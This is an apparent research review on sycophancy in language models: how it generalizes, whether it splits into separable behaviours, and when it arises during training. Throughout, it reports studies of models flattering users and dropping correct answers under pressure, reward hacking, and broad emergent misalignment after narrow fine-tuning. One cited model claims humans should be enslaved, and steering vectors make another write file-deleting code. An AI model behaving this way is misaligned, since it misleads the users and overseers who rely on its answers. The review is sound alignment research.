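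Sycophancy seems to depend less on how the user phrases the message than one might expect. Chen and colleagues, who traced the attention heads that carry a user's opinion, compared several ways of stating a wrong opinion. In all three of their models, sycophancy was more common when the user gave the opinion only after the first answer, or described the wrong option without naming it, than when the user named it in a single message. If the habit were tied to that last template, it would have become rarer when the phrasing changed.

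Sycophancy also looks broad compared with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that methods for making a model's behaviour more consistent reliably suppressed reward hacking but amplified sycophancy. The paper's explanation is that a hack depends on the details of a particular test, whereas agreeing with the user works almost anywhere. The sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, so a behaviour can have many triggers and still take much the same form.

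Steering experiments add little evidence about whether sycophancy generalizes narrowly. They can show that a vector built from one set of questions works on another, as Genadi and colleagues' attention-head directions did to a lesser extent on exam questions. But this measures how widely the intervention works, and a vector might fail on the inputs where the model is most sycophantic. How well steering extends to agents and unfamiliar formats also remains to be measured.

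### Does the word name one behaviour?

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours they studied by whether a reply defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Of these papers, 44 covered open agreement with a false claim, while only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard of feedback.

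This matters when people compare models. Ye and colleagues report that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures giving in to factual rebuttals, and as the least sycophantic on a benchmark of social validation. Each ranking could be accurate for the behaviour it measures.

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Nearly all of them (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed a lot about what it includes. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deferential language averaged close to zero. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, on a scale where 1 would mean that all experts gave identical ratings. The reliability of the group average was 0.960, but that figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If one rater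 has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which comes to 0.96 for r = 0.184 and k = 106. Averaging so many people produces a stable ranking even when they agree very little.

Some of the disagreement may come from how people use a seven-point scale. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* supports the opposite view, since people's ratings of chatbot conversations fell into three factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) that share an overall construct. Neither result shows what happens inside a model. Researchers could disagree about what counts as sycophancy even if the word names a single mechanism, and users could see one personality in behaviours that a model produces through separate mechanisms. Steering is more useful here because telling the mechanisms apart requires an intervention.

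### Agreement, praise and true claims

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the models could answer correctly on their own. Agreeing with a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5 counts as sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with a user who says 6 counts as genuine agreement. Exaggerated praise of the user counts as sycophantic praise, whichever answer the model gives. The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for each of the three behaviours and steered with it at every layer.

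The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the behaviour they were steering and in whichever of the other two changed more.

| Model | Direction | Intended change | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
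| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The separation of praise from agreement is convincing, because steering Qwen towards either praise or false agreement did not appreciably increase the other.

The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker, because of the model's agreement rates before steering. The Qwen model already accepted every correct claim and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. If the model had only one general tendency to agree, strengthening it would increase sycophantic agreement but could not raise genuine agreement, which was already at its maximum. Weakening it would reduce genuine agreement but could hardly lower sycophantic agreement, which was already near zero. A single tendency would therefore also produce the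 small side effects.

The geometry has a similar ambiguity. In Qwen's early layers the two agreement directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 that they are perpendicular. By layer 25 it is about 0.07. This looks like one signal splitting into two. But suppose the activations contain one signal a for whether the model agrees and a perpendicular signal t for whether the user's claim is true, and that the four combinations are equally common. The difference-of-means direction for sycophantic agreement is then proportional to a − t and the one for genuine agreement to a + t, so that

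cosine = (|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

When t is tiny, the cosine is close to 1. When t reaches 93% of the length of a, the cosine falls to 0.07, even though both directions still share a single agreement signal. A model that computes midway whether the user is right would show this pattern. This is plausible given Pandey's evidence that models detect the errors they endorse.

A harder test partly resolves these doubts. On misconception questions from TruthfulQA, Qwen agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs before steering and with true claims in 6.2%, so false agreement could move in either direction. Steering along the genuine-agreement direction still changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as anything else, even though it was rare to begin with. A single tendency to agree would be unlikely to produce this result, so the two kinds of agreement seem at least partly separable,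 though less cleanly than the main experiment suggests.

Sycophancy may have separable parts even though earlier researchers could steer it with one vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that a difference of means taken over mixed examples overlaps with each part. The average of two perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine of 0.71 with both, so adding it shifts the model's activations along both. If a vector computed from mixed examples reduces flattery and false agreement together, that is therefore no evidence that they share a mechanism.

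Training a model towards one behaviour can also change another, even if the two can be separated within the trained model. Ye and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic.

### Facts and opinions in two models

False agreement about facts and agreement about opinions might also be distinct from each other. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, borrowed a method from cognitive science. Psychologists treat two mental processes as distinct if each can fail while the other keeps working. The equivalent test for a language model is to learn the representation of one subtype and see whether it works on the other.

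For each subtype, they generated 3,000 short conversations. In each, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects or disputes it, and the user pushes back with one of ten phrases, such as "No, that's not true." The models wrote the next reply. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a human annotator agreed with its labels on 88% of a sample. The final datasets held 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations of each subtype for each model, with average lengths matched.

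The probes read the residual stream at the end of the reply. For steering, the table gives the largest change in the sycophancy rate across the strengths tested, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe on factual replies (AUROC) | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe on opinion replies | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion replies | 0.93 | 0.92 |
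| Opinion probe on factual replies | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Factual vector on factual sycophancy | 68 points | 22 points |
| Opinion vector on factual sycophancy | 64 points | 11 points |
| Opinion vector on opinion sycophancy | 80 points | 59 points |
| Factual vector on opinion sycophancy | 82 points | 19 points |
| Cosine between the two vectors | +0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, either vector can replace the other with almost the same effect. In Llama, the vectors are nearly perpendicular, and each kind of sycophancy responds at most half as much to the other kind's vector as to its own. The two kinds of sycophancy can therefore share one representation or have separate ones, depending on the model.

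The Gemma probes may work partly by detecting wording. A classifier that used only the words in each reply scored 0.97 on Gemma's factual replies and 0.91 on its opinion replies, within 0.02 of the activation probes. If Gemma starts every sycophantic reply with some version of "You are absolutely right to challenge me", a probe could transfer by detecting that phrase. In Llama, the activation probes beat the word-based classifier by 0.03 and 0.08. Wording is a less likely explanation for the steering results, because the vector changed what the model went on to write.

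Baez and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Llama somewhat further with two separate vectors than with one combined vector. The lowest rates they could reach with the combined vector without spoiling the replies were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With two vectors, each at its own strength, the rates fell to 9% and 7%. Part of the gain may come from a larger search, because two adjustable strengths offer many more combinations than one.

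Gemma has a shared direction for sycophancy about facts and opinions, but it was much more sycophantic about facts. Before the researchers balanced the data, it gave in on 74.0% of the factual conversations and 25.9% of the opinion ones, excluding unclear replies. Llama, which has separate directions, was more even, at 33.6% and 44.0%. So the two subtypes can share a representation even when one is much easier to trigger than the other.

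### What else sycophancy training changes

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) treated sycophancy as a mild case of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of its training objective but defeats its purpose. According to Ye and colleagues' summary, models trained to seek approval in simple interactions could go on to more strategic ways of obtaining reward, and standard harmlessness training didn't reliably prevent this. If that result holds generally, sycophancy is not narrow in its consequences, even if a vector can easily suppress it.

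*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) tests more directly whether training for sycophancy causes broader misalignment, and reports a milder effect. Baek, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS and Qwen models to give sycophantic answers to questions that reveal the user's views. They then measured truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests, willingness to lie, and answers to open questions, such as what the model would do with power. Misalignment rose by less than five percentage points on every measure.

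Sycophancy training did change how the models used type hints, which are optional labels in Python code for the kinds of data a program handles. The researchers had taught the models, through synthetic documents, that Python code written during an evaluation should include type hints. They then gave the models programming questions accompanied by text in the style of either an AI researcher or an ordinary user. After sycophancy training, the models' use of type hints tracked the writing style more closely, and this increase was statistically significant in three of the four models.

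Baek and colleagues describe this as greater awareness of being evaluated. A simpler explanation is that the training questions rewarded the models for detecting who was writing, and the models kept doing so after training. Even if so, the training had an effect that no measure of agreement would have shown.

These models learned to echo opinions about politics and language research, so it would be premature to conclude that sycophancy training is otherwise harmless. A dataset in which the assistant endorses users' dangerous medical beliefs would also be a sycophancy dataset, and it would closely resemble the bad medical advice that other researchers have used to make models broadly misaligned.

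### Emergent misalignment: compact and broad at once

Those researchers were studying emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write insecure code. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved.

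*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) is evidence against inferring that a behaviour is narrow because its mechanism is compact. The paper reports a single sparse-autoencoder feature, which it calls the "toxic persona" feature, that steers a model towards misalignment. The pretraining documents that activate this feature most strongly contain quotations from morally questionable characters.

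The components involved can also be few. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. On prompts outside those subjects, the copies gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head's output moved the original model towards a misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

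They then let each copy write freely, but replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replies stayed coherent, so the drop doesn't come from breaking the model. The test used only nine prompts, and the medical copy wrote the response pairs used for all three rankings, which could make the lists of heads more alike. Still, five heads out of 576 accounted for most of a very broad change in two of the copies, and a good part of it in the third.

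An even smaller intervention can produce the effect without any fine-tuning. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* (an online post) describes vectors optimized on a single example to make a Qwen coding model write malicious code, such as a command that deletes every file on a server. The post combines these vectors with a second vector that discourages refusals, then tests the model on unrelated questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model used the word "suppress" in 3 to 19 of 100 answers, depending on the vector. It never used the word without steering or with the anti-refusal vector alone. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a vector from one narrow fine-tune produced harmful answers across many unrelated subjects.

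The four malicious-code vectors point in only partly similar directions. Their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.217 to 0.374, with a median of 0.272, whereas random vectors would typically have cosines of about 0.01. If each vector combined one shared direction with a part of its own, perpendicular to that direction and to the other vectors' parts, a pairwise cosine of 0.272 would put each vector's cosine with the shared direction at about 0.52. Much of each vector could then be specific to its piece of code. Raising the strength of one vector showed this specific part, as the answers turned from general talk of control to hacking and code.

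One vector can therefore have very broad effects, so finding a vector that lowers sycophancy doesn't show that sycophancy is narrow. The case doesn't show that sycophancy is broad either, because insecure code and dangerous advice harm people in ways that agreeing about politics usually doesn't, and Baek and colleagues' sycophantic models stayed close to where they started.

### What a transferring vector leaves open

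Steering provides more evidence about related behaviours than about the other two kinds of breadth. If a vector built only from disputes about facts also controls agreement about opinions, and random vectors of the same size don't, then the model processes the two in partly the same way. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector from one task is unlikely to strongly affect another by accident. When the transfer works in both directions and the vectors are closely aligned, as in Gemma, a shared representation is the natural explanation.

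Consequences are another matter, because they involve a comparison between two sets of weights. Let B be the rate of some other behaviour, such as lying to users. Let θ be a model's weights before sycophancy training and θ′ its weights afterwards. A steering experiment on the original model measures

B(θ, with vector) − B(θ, without vector)

The consequence of the training is

B(θ′, without vector) − B(θ, without vector)

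Sycophancy training can change things that the vector doesn't affect. Baek and colleagues' models, for example, may have learned to pay closer attention to who was writing, which is distinct from agreeing with that person. Conversely, a vector might make the original model lie more even though sycophancy training never changes the weights in that way. How training changes a model can also depend on the training method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), fine-tuning a Qwen model through a small adapter moved it towards a misalignment direction on one probe, while full fine-tuning moved it away. The contrast was less clear on a second probe.

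Two models that have learned the same bad behaviour can differ in what else they learned. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose as models learned to hack their rewards, but not in training runs where they never learned to. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, however, the models that hacked were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to. If a vector suppressed hacking equally well in models trained with and without such prompts, we couldn't tell from that which of them had also become misaligned in other ways.

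To find out what sycophancy training teaches, researchers need to train matched copies of a model, one with sycophantic answers and one without, and test both on tasks where there is nobody to agree with. They could then steer the sycophantic copy by subtracting the sycophancy vector. If this also reversed the changes on those tasks, the changes would depend on the same direction as the sycophancy. Haseeb and Tahir ran this kind of experiment on emergent misalignment by replacing heads. Baek and colleagues had suitable models for one on sycophancy, but they steered a model without the sycophancy training.

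## Whether sycophancy was absent from the pretrained model

Some people call sycophancy superficial because they think post-training added it to a model that had only learned to predict text. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, post-training is called superficial for the opposite reason, that the abilities were already in the base model. Evidence that sycophancy was present in the pretrained model could therefore count against calling sycophancy superficial in the first sense, but support calling post-training superficial in the second.

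| Finding | Superficial alignment hypothesis | Training-artifact argument |
|---|---|---|
| The base model is already sycophantic. | Post-training only brought the behaviour out, so post-training is superficial. | The behaviour has older roots, so sycophancy isn't superficial. |
| The base model isn't sycophantic. | Post-training created something new, so post-training isn't superficial. | The behaviour is a late addition, so sycophancy is superficial. |

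The two views are logically compatible, since the hypothesis is about post-training and the artifact argument is about sycophancy. But applying evidence from one debate to the other is likely to lead to the wrong conclusion. The sleeper-agent experiments also showed that a behaviour learned late in training can be hard to remove.

Early measurements disagreed on whether pretrained models were sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews them. By its account, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of that test on OpenAI's base models and found very little or no sycophancy. The same year, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base versions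 of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters or more.

### Firmness, push and flips

Yao and colleagues suspected that part of the disagreement came from counting changed answers. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, where a lineage runs from a base model to a released one. The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each multiple-choice question appeared once by itself and once after a line such as "I think the answer is B", and the researchers read off the probability of each option letter. For a question that the model gets right by itself, and a suggestion that names a wrong option, they define

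gap₀ = log p₀(right answer) − log p₀(suggested answer)

push = gap₀ − gap

where p₀ is a probability without the suggestion, and gap is the same difference with the suggestion in the prompt. The model's firmness is gap₀, the lead of its own answer over the suggested one. The push is how much of that lead the suggestion takes away. A flip, in which the suggested answer becomes the model's answer, can happen only if the push is at least as large as gap₀.

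A push of 1.5 towards the suggested answer changes the model's answer if its own answer leads by 1.0, but not if it leads by 2.0. A lead of 1.0 means the model favours its own answer by 2.7 to 1. The push divides those odds by 4.5, which puts the suggested answer ahead. A lead of 2.0 means odds of 7.4 to 1, so after the same push the model still favours its own answer by 1.6 to 1.

Suppose a base model answers five questions with two options each, and its preferred answers lead by 0.5, 1.0, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.0. A suggestion that reduces each lead by 1.5 flips three answers. If post-training doubles every lead and increases the suggestion's effect to 1.8, only one answer flips. The flip rate falls from 60% to 20%, although the suggestion has more influence.

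Something like this happens in real models. Post-training made the top answer's typical lead over the runner-up two to twenty times as large, while accuracy on three of the four question sets changed by only a few points. When the user wrote "I think the answer is X", the released models changed their answers less often than their base models, even though the user's statement influenced them at least as much. Their firmness also makes their wrong answers harder to correct. Most of the steering experiments counted changed answers or agreement, so a vector that did well in them may have weakened the user's influence or only made the model firmer.

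### Deference in base models

To see whether base models defer, Yao and colleagues varied who makes the claim, how reliable that person is and how confidently they speak. They ranked the suggestions by how hard they pushed the model on average, then chose ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's suggestion pushes harder than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Across all lineages and question sets, the comparison had the same result in the base model and the released model descended from it in 196 of 200 cases.

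Post-training mostly changed the size of the effects. In the base models, the strongest and weakest suggestions differ by only one or two units of push. That gap is several times as large in the released OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, but in the models built on Llama 3.1 it is about the same as in their base model.

Yao and colleagues conclude that deference comes from pretraining. That seems right, but the base models' deference is weak, and much of a suggestion's effect comes from naming an option rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. Compared with that sentence, a suggestion from a professor or the user added about one unit in the base models, and one from the unreliable stranger added roughly nothing. No suggestion made a model less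 likely to choose the option it named, though a claim from someone who is nearly always wrong should have done so if the models were sensibly accounting for the source's reliability.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave models seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer, worked examples with wrong labels, and a fake earlier answer from the assistant. The table shows how many times each model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the cue's answer with it.

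| Family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Yao and colleagues also tested four of these base models. Firmness can't explain the difference between the studies, because firmer models should flip less often, not hundreds of times more often. Reporting counts explains some of the difference, since a base model that gets few questions right has few chances to flip. But Gupta and colleagues also calculated a rate for OLMo-2, and it rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

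I suspect the prompts matter most. Yao and colleagues ended every prompt with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token even for a model that was not trained on chats. Gupta and colleagues gave the base models the same prompts as the assistants, which asked for a single letter. A base model may not treat that request as an instruction, in which case its ranking of the letters would reveal little about the question or the cue. Yao and colleagues' design comes closer to testing how a base model behaves when it can follow the prompt, which is the behaviour that matters here.

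Qwen2.5, the exception in the table, raises a different problem because its developers used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for its behaviour, though they couldn't test it. If they are right, the "pretrained" model had already learned from assistants, and knowing whether sycophancy came before post-training can't tell us whether it came from text prediction or from training to be helpful.

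### Capitulation and whose answer it was

To measure capitulation, Yao and colleagues let the model answer an exam question and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They could measure only three base models, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped replying with a letter in the second turn. These three abandoned at most about 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none of their firmest. The released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest fifth. At equal firmness, every post-trained checkpoint gave in more often than its base model.

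Models changed their answers much more often when the user named an alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", post-trained models changed their answers to 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. At each stage of post-training, the OLMo-2 model changed all of its firmest answers. The Llama 3.1 base model also changed about half of its answers, however firm they were, so the near-absence of capitulation applies mainly when the user expresses doubt without naming an alternative.

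Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found capitulation much earlier in training. They followed 741 checkpoints of 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. A typical trial starts with a short confession from someone who put peanuts in a friend's cookies "because he is deathly allergic to nuts". The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another. The user then states the opposite opinion, expresses doubt or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Capitulation is

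S = average of [P(change | opposing opinion) − P(change | neutral remark)]

with the average taken over both planted verdicts. The subtraction matters a great deal in pretrained models. At the end of OLMo-3 7B's first stage of pretraining, the model changed the planted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark, when nobody had disagreed with it.

In most lineages, S was already well above zero before post-training, but it rose at different points. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first available checkpoint. In OLMo-3 7B, S jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training. Mid-training is a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, selected mix of data, which here included instructions. In Apertus 8B, S stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at supervised fine-tuning. S typically changed by 0.11 between the base model and the released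 one, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

The two studies seem to contradict each other on capitulation, but they measured it quite differently.

| | Yao and colleagues | Huang and Cai |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | The model's own, if correct | Planted by the researchers |
| Questions | Mostly exam questions with up to four options | Moral verdicts, with some factual claims |
| Prompt format | Chat template | Plain "User" and "Assistant" labels |
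| Main kind of objection | Doubt without an alternative | An opinion that names the other verdict |
| Measure | Share of correct answers abandoned, at equal firmness | Changes of verdict beyond those after a neutral remark |

The planted answers probably matter most. Suppose a model would have called the peanut trick wrong, but the researchers planted the answer "acceptable". If the user objects and the model switches to "wrong", this counts as capitulation, even though the model has only returned to the verdict it favoured. Subtracting the neutral condition removes the cases in which the model would have switched back anyway, but not those in which the objection prompted it to. The other design avoids this problem because the model starts from its own correct answer. But planting gives every checkpoint the same starting point, whereas a model's own answers change in number and firmness during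 training.

The prompt format may also hide capitulation in base models, which have had little or no training on chat templates. Yao and colleagues tested their checkpoints with and without the template and found that it neither created nor removed the behaviour, but OLMo-2's base model still dropped out of the conversation test. They also cite Genadi and colleagues, who found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandon answers under a bare challenge about half the time. The safest reading is that some base models rarely give up their own correct answers when a user merely expresses doubt. Many base models give up an answer that someone else wrote, especially if the user suggests a different one.

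### Which questions a model gives in on

Two models can capitulate equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai therefore recorded an "item map" for each checkpoint, which lists how strongly pressure affects the model on each of 240 items. They asked how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicts the released model's map, after allowing for the items on which the earlier checkpoint changes its verdict without any pressure. Their score is

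I = 1 − (prediction error with the map) / (prediction error without it)

computed on items held out from the fitting. A score of 0 means that the earlier map adds nothing, and the released model itself scores 1.

Base models had a median score of 0.03. In the OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 training runs, checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning scored between 0.39 and 0.89, and most of the rest of the pattern appeared during preference optimization. So a base model can already capitulate a lot, but where it capitulates does little to predict where the released model will.

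A low score could also mean that base models' maps are mostly noise. Noise may be part of the explanation, since even neighbouring checkpoints of OLMo-3 had maps with little in common during pretraining. But K2-Horizon's map was fairly stable during mid-training and still predicted little of the final one. Models with a shared base also ended up with different maps. Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base. On the peanut case, an opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's probability of changing its verdict from 0.12 to 0.94, but Meta's only from 0.49 to 0.60.

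Supervised fine-tuning seems to cause much of the change. Five OLMo-3 models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The base model's map predicted theirs far better than it predicted those of models that had been fine-tuned, with scores from 0.33 to 0.94. However, these five models may simply have changed less overall.

A released model's own earlier checkpoints can help testers predict where it will be sensitive to pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict the fifth of items on which Tülu-3 70B was most sensitive. The list from its own preference-stage checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list from a sibling model with the same base. Guessing would give 20%.

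### Fine-tuning, preferences and amplification

Yang and colleagues ran three benchmarks on their three models' checkpoints to find out how much preference optimization contributes to sycophancy. The factual benchmark measures how often a model drops a correct maths or medical answer after a rebuttal. The opinion benchmark measures how often it sides with the user's stated views, so 50% is neutral. The social benchmark averages measures of behaviours such as validating the user's feelings and accepting the user's framing. All scores are percentages.

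| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
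| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference optimization. Preference optimization raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered sycophancy in four others and left it unchanged in one.

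The 92% figure slightly overstates the contribution of supervised fine-tuning because it measures sycophancy from zero. It comes from Tülu 3 on the opinion benchmark, where a model that ignored the user would score about 50%. Measured from 50%, supervised fine-tuning still accounts for 34.8 of the 42 points reached after preference optimization, or 83%. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, followed the final round of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check.

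The base scores are the least reliable numbers in the table. All three base models look more sycophantic than their fine-tuned versions on the factual benchmark, but that benchmark has no neutral condition, and Huang and Cai's results show how often a base model changes an answer for no reason. Many base-model replies were also malformed. On the social benchmark, Yang and colleagues scored the base models only on coherent replies, which were 15% to 48% of the total.

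Yang and colleagues also used a sycophancy direction to score the training data, and found that the four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from supervised fine-tuning. It isn't clear that the direction picks out sycophancy here. The top dataset for OLMo 3 consists of maths problems about invented people, including a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows. They note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words.

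Preferences may also have entered through the fine-tuning data. Much of it is synthetic text from leading commercial models, which had already gone through preference training. A model that imitates their answers could pick up habits that human raters rewarded, without any preference training of its own. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical account of what preference training can do to a habit that already exists. In the idealized version of RLHF, the developers maximize a reward r while penalizing departures from the starting model. The best solution is

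π(y) = π₀(y) e^{βr(y)} / Z

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving reply y, β is the strength of the optimization, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let A be 1 for replies that endorse the user's false belief and 0 for the others. It follows that

change in the rate of endorsement = Cov(A, e^{βr}) / Z

with the covariance computed over the starting model's own replies. Sycophancy rises if the starting model's agreeable replies tend to be among its better-rewarded ones, and falls if its corrections are. If all agreeable replies earn one reward and all corrections earn another that is lower by d, the formula says that training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^{βd}.

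| Agreement before training | After, with βd = 1 | After, with βd = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% | 97% |

In this model, preference training can't create agreement that the starting model never produces. But it can raise the rate of agreement from 1% to 60%, and it would be misleading to say that such a habit was "already in" the starting model. The starting model is also the one that enters preference training, which is normally a fine-tuned checkpoint and not the pretrained model.

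This account fits the mixed results fairly well, since the direction of the change depends on the reward and on what the starting model tends to say. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. In Yao and colleagues' conversation test, preference optimization made Tülu-3 capitulate less and OLMo-2 more. The preference stage can therefore substantially amplify sycophancy in one training recipe and mildly reduce it in another.

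### What a direction in the base model shows

Steering a finished model cannot show whether its sycophancy arose during pretraining or later, because a vector could work equally well in either case. Vectors taken from earlier checkpoints are more informative.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions about how to behave, so they described a character called Alex, who was either sycophantic or the opposite, and had the model continue sentences about what Alex would do. They then filtered the continuations and took the difference in average activations between the two sets, as is usual for persona vectors.

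Researchers could build a sycophancy steering vector after about 12.6 billion tokens, within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model's text was too incoherent for the method to work. Adding the vector to the model at that checkpoint raised the sycophancy rating that a judge model gave its text by 12 points out of 100, although at several of the next checkpoints the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Random vectors of the same size mostly lowered the rating.

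Vectors from the base checkpoints also raised the rating of the released Instruct model, which had been through all of post-training, by about 3 to 11 points. The vector from the final base checkpoint raised it by 7, and the Instruct model's own vector raised it by 20 at the same strength. These effects are modest given that the added vector was half as long as a typical activation at that layer, but they show that some of the early direction survives post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that "pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume", which is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

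For sycophancy, that conclusion goes further than the evidence. The vector comes from a model writing about a flatterer because the prompt described one. A model that predicts text from novels and internet forums needs to be able to write flatterers, along with many other characters. The researchers found an "evil" vector at the same early checkpoint by the same method, and few people would infer that the base model was already evil. A direction in the base model shows that it has a usable representation of sycophancy, which later training can draw on, but doesn't show whether the model behaves sycophantically by deferring to its own users.

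Yang and colleagues derived their base-model directions from a test closer to the behaviour. They gave each base model five solved examples to establish the format, then a question from a user who had stated a view. The Llama 3.1 base model put 68% of its probability on the user's side, and steering could lower this to about 50% or raise it to about 74%. For SmolLM3's base model, the unsteered figure was 72%, and steering could lower it to about 60% or raise it to about 82%. The evidence of sycophancy in these base models is the unsteered 68% and 72%, which can be measured without a vector. Steering also shows that the model's choice responds to the direction, though some of the response may be a general preference for one answer letter or for the word "Agree".

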